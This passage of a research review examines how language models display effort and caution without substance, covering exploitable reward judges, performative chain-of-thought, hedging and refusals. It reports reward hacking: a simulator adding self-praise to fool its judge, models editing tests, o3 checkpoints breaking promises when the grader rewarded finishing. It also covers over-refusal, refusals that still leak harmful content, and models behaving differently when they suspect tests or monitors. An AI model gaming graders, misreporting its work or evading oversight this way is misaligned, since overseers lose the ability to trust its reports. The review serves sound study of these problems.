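Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by training new judges on examples of it. They started with 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had already marked YES or NO. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one included the words "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences NO, added them to the original data and trained two judges, called Master-RMs, from Qwen2.5 models. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples.

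The smaller Master-RM accepted empty responses only 0.1 percent of the time on average, and at most 2.9 percent of the time for any combination of response and question set. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted them 12.6 percent of the time on average, and training on the original 160,000 examples alone reduced this to 1.1 percent, so the truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Adding them mattered most in the worst case, where it cut the rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

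The repaired judge assessed real answers about as well as the judge trained without the truncated answers. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the other judge, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These tests used a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps trying new ones. A search for phrases similar to the original English ones quickly found more that worked on GPT-4o. For example, it accepted "Let's do this step by step" on half of the arithmetic problems. Zhao and colleagues do not establish whether judges give undue credit for signs of reflection and self-checking at the end of an answer. Such signs are closer to what a capable model would produce, because they can accompany a complete and plausible solution.

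### A simulator that praised its own predictions

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case in which the model learned to write more explicit claims of good work. The developers were training a language model to simulate the software that agents use. For example, the simulator had to predict what a computer would print in response to a terminal command. A model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, for a maximum of 25 points.

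The simulator learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The praise signaled to the judge that the prediction was good, although a reader could mistake it for a report from the simulated software.

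The developers made three changes. First, they narrowed what the judge could score, so that content with only one correct form had to match exactly and self-praise there earned no credit. Second, they showed the judge only the prediction, without the simulator's reasoning. Third, they added programs that checked some of the predictions and awarded 0 or 25 points. They combined these scores with the judge's in a ratio of one to nine.

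That ratio limits how much the automatic checks can deter self-praise. If it means that the judge supplies 90 percent of a prediction's reward and the check 10 percent, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points. Self-praise that caused a failure would still raise the total reward if it added more than about 2.8 points to the judge's score. If the prediction would have failed the check anyway, adding praise brings no further penalty. The other two changes are therefore important, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no figures for how much the praise inflated scores or how well each change worked.

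### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The simulator's praise could have been a habit that happened to earn points, or the model could have inferred what its judge would reward. Højmark and colleagues designed their counterfactual test to distinguish these possibilities. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, about a fictional world in which a grader rewards something other than what another party wants. In one version, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops; a second version swaps these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

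The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader wants it, users don't}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{users want it, grader doesn't})$$

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on those wishes, so the copies can't imitate an example. The documents must also include a second party with the opposite preference, because in preliminary trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

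Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on some others.

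Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One version of the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other version swapped them. The copies broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
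|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the experiment didn't create the dishonesty behind the 87 percent figure. But the rate fell to 9 percent when the model believed that its grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. An evaluator who saw only the honest behaviour could easily mistake it for a stable commitment to honesty.

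In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken promises as failures. After reasoning that the grader would run unit tests and fail it for giving up, it made a promise and broke it.

The grader gap was also larger after training that rewarded cheating. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks where they could earn rewards by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing them can't by itself explain the larger gaps. Comparing these models with ones trained just as long on tests they couldn't edit would show how much of the increase came from cheating and how much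 from reinforcement learning in general.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The models sometimes failed to recall information from the documents, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model, such as vigji's on Olmo 3, is hard to interpret.

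### Learned displays and exploitable graders

Zhao and colleagues chose the empty responses themselves, so their false positive rates show only that the judges were exploitable. In the collapsed training run, a policy did learn to exploit a judge. Its responses look like the start of reasoning, but the judge probably didn't reward them as a sign of effort.

The self-praising simulator is better evidence of a learned display, because its output included claims of success and the judge gave it higher scores for them. The long answers that Singhal and colleagues reported are another example. The invented statistics that Wen and colleagues reported also fit the description, but they may have resulted from faulty training code.

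Højmark and colleagues' results concern a more general ability to adapt to the grader. Double quotes and list comprehensions aren't signs of effort, but a model that adapts its coding style and honesty to its grader could also learn to show whatever signs of effort the grader rewards. Their experiments did not test this.

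## Reasoning text written after the answer is settled

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can look like deliberation, with options weighed, doubts raised and work checked, even if the model's answer was settled from the start. To find out when the answer was settled, researchers look for the commitment point, the earliest point in the chain of thought at which they can recover the final answer and after which it no longer changes. If the text after that point continues as if the question were still open, they call it "performative reasoning". The term describes only a mismatch between what the model writes and its internal state, and doesn't imply that the model is writing for an audience.

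### Three ways to find the commitment point

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for predicting a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from the first part of its chain of thought.

One method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to extract information from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. The researchers trained probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. On DeepSeek-R1, a probe that looked at one token at a time was right 32 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far was right 88 percent of the time, averaged over positions in the text.

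In another method, forced answering, the researchers cut the chain of thought short, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of an answer, and record how likely the model is to choose each option.

The last method uses a monitor, a second language model that reads the text so far and predicts the answer the first model will give. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

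None of the methods measures commitment perfectly. A probe can show that information about the answer is present, but not that the model is using it. The probe might also partly work out the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random labels, and that probe did no better than chance. But random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so the probe would have failed whether or not it could work out answers itself. Forced answering avoids this problem because the model itself answers, but the answer may be a guess that the model would have revised. The monitor can detect only what the text discloses.

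### A question on which the methods disagree

In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. Once the model has read the question, the probe gives option B a probability of over 90 percent. The model then writes that it needs to "recall the term" and goes through all four options three times, while the probability for B stays the same.

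A monitor that follows its instructions should reply "N/A" while the model is only reviewing the options, because the instructions classify this as neutral. Forced answering usually gives the same result as the probe on easy questions like this one. A reader of the text would therefore place the commitment point much later than the other two methods do.

Another example shows that early confidence isn't always commitment. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90 percent after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe changed to "None of the above". Stopping it at 90 percent would have given the wrong answer. Researchers can be sure of a commitment point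 only once they have the whole chain of thought.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

They define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and either the probe or forced answering. To get one number for each model and dataset, they compared how fast the two accuracies rise over the chain of thought:

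$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Each Δ is the average slope of a method's accuracy. Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.95, while the probe's goes from 0.87 to 0.95. The rate is then 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
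| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy started well below the probe's and caught up, not that 41.7 percent of the text was performative. A rate near zero means only that the two accuracies rose at about the same speed, so a probe that stayed ahead by a constant margin would also give a rate of zero.

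DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that on questions that mostly need recall, it has an answer at the start and reasons anyway, while on hard questions it works the answer out as it writes. The difference is smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. The probe may partly explain this. Boppana and colleagues trained it only on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond it predicted GPT-OSS's answers 51 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for DeepSeek-R1. But forced answering, which needs no trained probe, shows the same pattern, so difficulty does matter, though how much depends on the model.

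Difficulty also depends on the model's ability. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe was accurate almost from the start.

The monitor was cautious about naming answers and so named them later, which probably widens all these gaps. But it had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so caution alone doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's two rates differ so much.

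### Words of doubt

A model that is certain of its answer throughout but writes "wait, let me reconsider" gives a particularly misleading impression of deliberation. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains of thought on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher from beginning to end. These chains contained about 20 such steps per 1,000, compared with 45 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 53 and 96.

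According to the paper's abstract, these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. That is too strong, because confident chains of thought still had many of these steps, though fewer than the others. If DeepSeek-R1's confident and less confident chains were equally long, about a quarter of the marked steps would be in the confident ones. Words of doubt are some evidence of real uncertainty, but they also appear when the probe detects none.

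They also do not reliably appear when the probe's prediction changes. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-OSS was less likely to show a marked step after a shift. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps counted and the threshold for a shift.

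### Commitment sentence by sentence

If performative reasoning were only a matter of easy questions, it should disappear when a model needs to reason. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this on three open models, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. They dropped every case in which the model was right without reasoning. In the rest, they forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence most:

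$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually settled the answer. The boundary came 43 to 68 percent of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the dataset, but often only 13 to 23 percent of the way through the reasoning of Google's Gemma 4. Its position depended more on the model than on the dataset.

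Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, by up to 5 in either direction, and forced a new answer. The model kept its original answer this often:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is biased towards that result, because the model could still read all of its early reasoning intact when the researchers changed late numbers, but had only the damaged part when they changed early ones. Changing half of the late numbers also overturned the answer in 28 percent of runs, so the model was still using that text when it answered. Late text may usually not change the answer because the two usually agree.

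Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced answers after each sentence, but they kept the easy cases. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during its reasoning in only 32 percent of queries, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Those averages combine very different tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
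|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 856 |

On the mathematics problems, the answer did change about three-quarters of the time. Choosing a tool hardly ever needed reasoning, which lowers the average considerably. The table also ignores new answers that lasted for only a few sentences. With those included, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about seven times per mathematics problem instead of 1.6 times. Still, even on much harder tests, 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

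### When the correct answer appears inside the model

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next token, to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 30 percent inside the model. They also checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average, ranging from 4 to 92 percent across combinations of model and problem set.

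Of the detected mismatches, 58.0 percent were "confabulated steps", where the internal signal barely changes as the text continues. One step could count as several kinds of mismatch.

The method also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. If a model immediately settles on a wrong answer and then writes ten paragraphs supporting it, the correct answer stays improbable inside the model and may never appear in the text, so the method would count those steps as agreement.

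Li and colleagues tested whether the confabulated steps contributed to the answer by replacing their text with other text. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did. Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence because confabulated steps, which come after the answer is settled, probably occur later than random ones, so cutting there keeps more of the useful reasoning.

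Agreement between the two checks tended to be lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set. This seems to conflict with the idea that models reason performatively mainly when they don't need to reason. But much of the correlation comes from ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. One model got 98.3 percent of the ProsQA puzzles right although its internal signal and its text agreed on only 33 percent of steps. Its written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to when it reached its answers, though it may have helped the model reach them.

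### Checks that confirm the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies late reasoning using only the text a model writes. It collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on mathematics problems, then used a language model to find each line that states a candidate answer. It calls the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections repeated the previous answer, and for most models less than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

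Models stated more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones, which Kang and colleagues call counterintuitive. Boppana and colleagues cite an earlier study by Palod and colleagues that likewise found only a brittle correlation between reasoning length and problem difficulty. The number of candidate answers does not measure length, however. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, they saved 49 percent of its tokens (about 2,800 per problem) on an easier set of problems and 23 percent (about 5,300 per problem) on a harder one. The model therefore wrote more after its first answer when the problem was hard, but this text was a smaller share of the whole.

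*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines the checks that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, make after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three correct answers wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

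The models were capable of checking their answers better. The researchers took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the text off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. With this prompt, the models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. A fresh attempt might have corrected some of them anyway, and because all 62 answers were wrong, the test doesn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would spoil. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked itself more effectively without this help, so shallow checking isn't inevitable in reasoning models.

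### What stopping early costs

If late text does nothing, a developer should be able to stop the model at the commitment point and lose nothing. In practice the developer has to detect that point as the model writes, which is harder than finding it afterwards. Four of the teams tried, and the table gives results from three of them:

| Study and task | Rule for stopping | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
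|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU | Probe is 95% confident | 80% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond | Probe is 80% confident | 40% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues, high-school mathematics | Probe detects the final answer once | 39% | 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues, high-school mathematics | Probe detects it five sentences in a row | 26% | 98% |
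| Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on mathematics | First candidate answer | 30% | 96% |

In their abstract, Boppana and colleagues report a 30 percent saving on GPQA-Diamond. The fourth team, Datta and colleagues, trained a probe to stop Qwen3-4B's reasoning early, which saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent.

In Kang and colleagues' test, the model kept 96 percent of its accuracy but gave about a quarter more wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, so the error rate rose from 15.3 to 19.1 percent. Some of these errors may have come from a detector that stopped the model before it had really proposed an answer. When the researchers allowed more reflection on problems that seemed likely to benefit, accuracy rose to 81.8 percent and the saving fell to 24.5 percent.

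### Models that used their reasoning

Some models reach their answer only near the end of their reasoning text. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems. They mainly studied why reasoning text becomes strange or unreadable during training, but they first checked that the models were using what they wrote.

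They gave each model progressively longer parts of its own reasoning and measured the probability of the answer it had originally given. This probability kept rising as the model saw more of the text in all the models and training runs except one group of Gemma models. They then replaced each model's reasoning with text of similar length about a different problem. This lowered the probability of the original answer by around 90 percentage points in the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning, and by around 40 in the equivalent Gemma models.

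The replacement test shows that the reasoning affected the models' answers, but not that the models needed it, because inserting the solution to another problem would naturally lead to a different number. The first test is better evidence that they needed it. Its result also fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that a small model settles on an answer later than a large one does on the same questions. The models in these tests wrote only a few lines of calculation and usually stopped once they had a total, which left little room for text written after the answer was settled.

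### Habit, checking, by-product or display

Most of these studies address the claim that displayed deliberation has no effect. They support it for much of the text that comes late in the reasoning, at least with regard to the final answer. They don't show why models write this text, which may have nothing to do with impressing a rater.

Models may write reasoning after the answer is settled simply out of habit. People who write worked solutions often explain why each option is right or wrong when they already know the answer, and models learn from such text. Kang and colleagues found direct evidence that models copy this style. They trained two models on correct solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers. Models trained on solutions with six candidates wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem than those trained on solutions with one, although no rater had scored their reasoning.

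The same experiment suggests that late text can be a by-product of training that improves the model in another way. The models trained on six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions exposed the models to more ways of solving a problem. If so, the models became better at solving problems and picked up the repetition at the same time. This resembles what Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it accompanies success.

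Text written after the answer is settled may also be real checking. A real check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, just as an empty one does. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and its check corrects three in ten of its errors and never changes a right answer. The check changes the answer in only 3 percent of cases, so an observer would call 97 percent of the checks confirmatory, yet accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent. Kang and colleagues' results look much like this, but the checks that Chen and colleagues examined in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ corrected almost nothing.

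Forcing an answer also tests for only one possible use of the text. Scalena and colleagues point out that late reasoning could help a model judge how confident it should be or handle a follow-up question.

Reasoning text written after the answer is settled is a learned display only if training rewarded it for looking like deliberation. None of these seven studies varied what a rater saw or rewarded, so none tests that explanation.

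### When the reward scored only the final answer

In some training, no rater reads the reasoning at all. The model writes its reasoning, *z*, and then an answer to the question, *x*. It receives 1 point if the answer matches the correct one, *y*, and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward on that question is

$$\sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

which is the chance of writing each chain of thought, multiplied by the chance that it leads to the right answer, and added up over all chains of thought. How the reasoning reads doesn't enter into it. If two chains of thought are equally likely to lead to the right answer, they earn the same reward, even if one is full of careful-sounding doubts and the other is gibberish. Sullivan and Koller prove that under such a reward, reasoning text can drift without limit from human language while the expected reward stays the same or rises.

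If a model was trained only in this way, it can't have learned to write reasoning after its answer was settled as a way to impress a rater. This is true even if the text has no effect on the answer and users later mistake it for careful thought.

The same reward also doesn't penalize length, so a check that corrects one answer in a thousand and spoils none still raises the average reward, however long it takes. Boppana and colleagues describe this in terms of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. A reward for correct answers tends to favour reasoning that is relevant and well supported, but not reasoning that is brief or clear. That could produce long, repetitive reasoning even if the model isn't writing for an audience.

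Real training is rarely this simple. Boppana and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers combined several rewards. According to Sullivan and Koller, an added penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. A penalty like that depends on the reasoning text, but it doesn't reward apparent effort.

People's preference for apparent effort could still affect the reasoning indirectly. Raters who score only final answers may prefer ones that sound thoughtful, and that style could spread to the reasoning because the same network writes both. Developers may also choose careful-looking chains of thought as examples for a model to imitate. In either case, the text written after the answer is settled would partly reflect what looked thoughtful or careful to someone, even if no rater scored it during reinforcement learning.

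An experimenter could test the direct route by training two copies of a model with the same reward for correct answers and having a rater also score the reasoning of one copy. If that copy came to write more doubts and checks after its commitment point than the other did, without becoming more accurate, the rater's preferences would be the likely cause. If the increase were the same in both copies, the rater could not be the cause.

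## Stated caution compared with actual uncertainty and conduct

A chatbot can appear cautious by hedging an answer, refusing a request or writing about safety before it acts. An investigator can check whether the caution is real by comparing each of these with the chatbot's actual uncertainty or conduct.

| Display of caution | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Hedged wording, such as "I think it was 1874" | How often the model gives a different answer to the same question |
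| Refusal | Whether an answer would have done harm, and whether the rest of the reply really withholds it |
| Written deliberation about safety | What the model then does, including when it doesn't suspect a test |

### Measuring whether a hedge is honest

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared two numbers for each claim *A* in a response. Decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only from the response's wording. Confidence, conf(*A*), comes from asking the model the same question *k* more times:

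$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

A response with *n* claims is faithful to the extent that the two numbers match:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \left|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\right|$$

The researchers used 20 new answers per question and had a model judge, Gemini Ultra, score the wording and spot contradictions. The judge's scores for phrases such as "highly likely" broadly agreed with a survey of what people take them to mean.

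Suppose a model gives 1874 as a minor poet's birth year, and 7 of 20 new answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.65. If it states the date flatly, decisiveness is 1 and faithfulness is 0.65. If it adds "but I'm not sure", and readers take that to mean a 60 percent chance that the date is right, faithfulness rises to 0.95. But if all 20 new answers had agreed with the date, the same hedge would score only 0.60, because it would understate the model's confidence.

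The measure doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. A model that gives the same wrong date every time has a confidence of 1, and stating that date without hedging counts as perfectly faithful. The measure also captures variation between separate attempts, whereas a commitment point concerns a single attempt.

A model that is usually sure could score well by always sounding sure, so Yona and colleagues gave ten levels of confidence equal weight in the average score. A model that never hedges then gets about 0.5. With an ordinary instruction, the five Gemini and GPT models they tested never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57, though that instruction was to answer in at most one sentence, which may have discouraged hedging. When told to hedge if uncertain, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.70.

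A score above 0.5, even one of 0.70, doesn't rule out indiscriminate hedging. A model that worded every answer as a 50 percent chance would score 0.75 without distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't, because the average gap between its wording and its confidence would be 0.25. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found only a weak correlation. *MetaFaith* (2025) adds a rank correlation to the score, and hedging every answer equally doesn't raise that correlation.

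Later measurements show little improvement. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7 on the same score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that a model uses the same phrase for very different levels of confidence in different sets of questions, often depending on how hard the questions are. For example, "probably" might mean 90 percent confidence in a geography quiz and 50 percent in a chemistry exam, so a reader can't simply learn what a model's hedges mean.

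### Whether raters reward hedging

People pay attention to hedges, even misplaced ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided turn by turn whether to accept what an AI partner told them. When the experimenters added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed.

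The experimenters then added hedges where the AI itself was uncertain, and 69 percent of the hedges fell on real errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57 to 41 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, while acceptance of correct turns hedged by mistake fell from 87 to 49 percent. If training rewarded acceptance, hedging would reduce the reward for right and wrong answers alike, so the AI would do best never to hedge.

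Reward models show a similar preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how an unbiased reward model that knows the subject should rank four answers:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All the reward models tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the right answer was hedged. The researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to expressed uncertainty and used it to correct the scores, which significantly reduced the bias in every model.

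Such a rater favours assertive answers, as did the people in Hosking and colleagues' study, so training with it would encourage models to sound confident. That could explain why the 2024 models never hedged unless prompted, though none of these studies tested this explanation.

Automatic scoring can make caution pay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test of factual knowledge that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model with probability *p* of being right gains from answering when

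$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

The threshold is 50 percent in this test, and it would be 75 percent if a wrong answer lost 3 points. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same, so the extra answers were roughly as likely to be wrong as right.

### Refusals triggered by words

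A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program is reacting to the word "kill", not to the harmless request. XSTest is a set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), XSTest's developers attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or sensitivity to certain words instead of their meaning. On OR-Bench, another test, models that were safer on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

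To separate the effects of harm and wording on refusal, a researcher has to vary them independently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports one such test, in which a model refused 66 percent of harmful requests with alarming words, 59 percent of harmful requests without them and 12 percent of harmless requests with them. Harm therefore mattered much more than wording.

Recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic tested them with single requests in seven languages, both without standing instructions and with those it uses on claude.ai.

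| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% → 1.54% | 96.67% → 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% → 0.47% | 96.34% → 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% → 0.59% | 96.94% → 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% → 0.34% | 94.67% → 99.53% |

The instructions increased both kinds of caution in every model. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. If 1 in 100 requests on these topics were harmful, then over 10,000 requests the instructions would prevent about 5 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and cause 34 needless refusals, or about seven refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That is easy to defend if the answer would help someone build a weapon, but harder if it would merely be in bad taste.

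A model is justified in refusing as a precaution only when it can't tell whether a request is harmful. Refusing to explain how to kill a frozen program prevents no harm, even though the word "kill" also appears in requests about serious crimes. If the model answers the same question when "kill" is replaced with "close", the word caused the refusal.

Anthropic openly accepts that the separate classifiers screening Fable 5.1's conversations about cybersecurity block some harmless uses, because the model is more capable in this area and the classifiers still make mistakes.

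### Refusals that don't hold

A model can also open cautiously and then provide the material it seemed to rule out. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 handled fewer harmful requests safely than Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection and then explained how to make injecting safer.

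That reply may reflect a sensible policy of reducing harm to people who will take the drug anyway. Anthropic deliberately graded these replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The refusal would be only for show if the rest of the reply supplied what the opening withheld, so a grader has to read the whole reply.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports clearer cases from a model that reads both text and images. In ten replies, the model refused in the first sentence and then gave the harmful content. When the researchers added an irrelevant image, the model refused all ten requests and did not go on to give the content, so its conduct depended on something unrelated to the harm.

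Automatic raters may encourage this pattern. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that safety classifiers sometimes label a harmful reply harmless when it contains a refusal phrase. A policy trained on those labels could be rewarded for including the phrase while still providing all the harmful content.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers also worry that a model behaves cautiously only because it thinks it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one test. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Writing less reasoning is a change in behaviour,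 but it doesn't show that the agents acted more carefully.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, differ on how often models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, while Mythos 5.1 was in line with its predecessors. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for suspicion in the model's internal activity. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse, or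 by how much.

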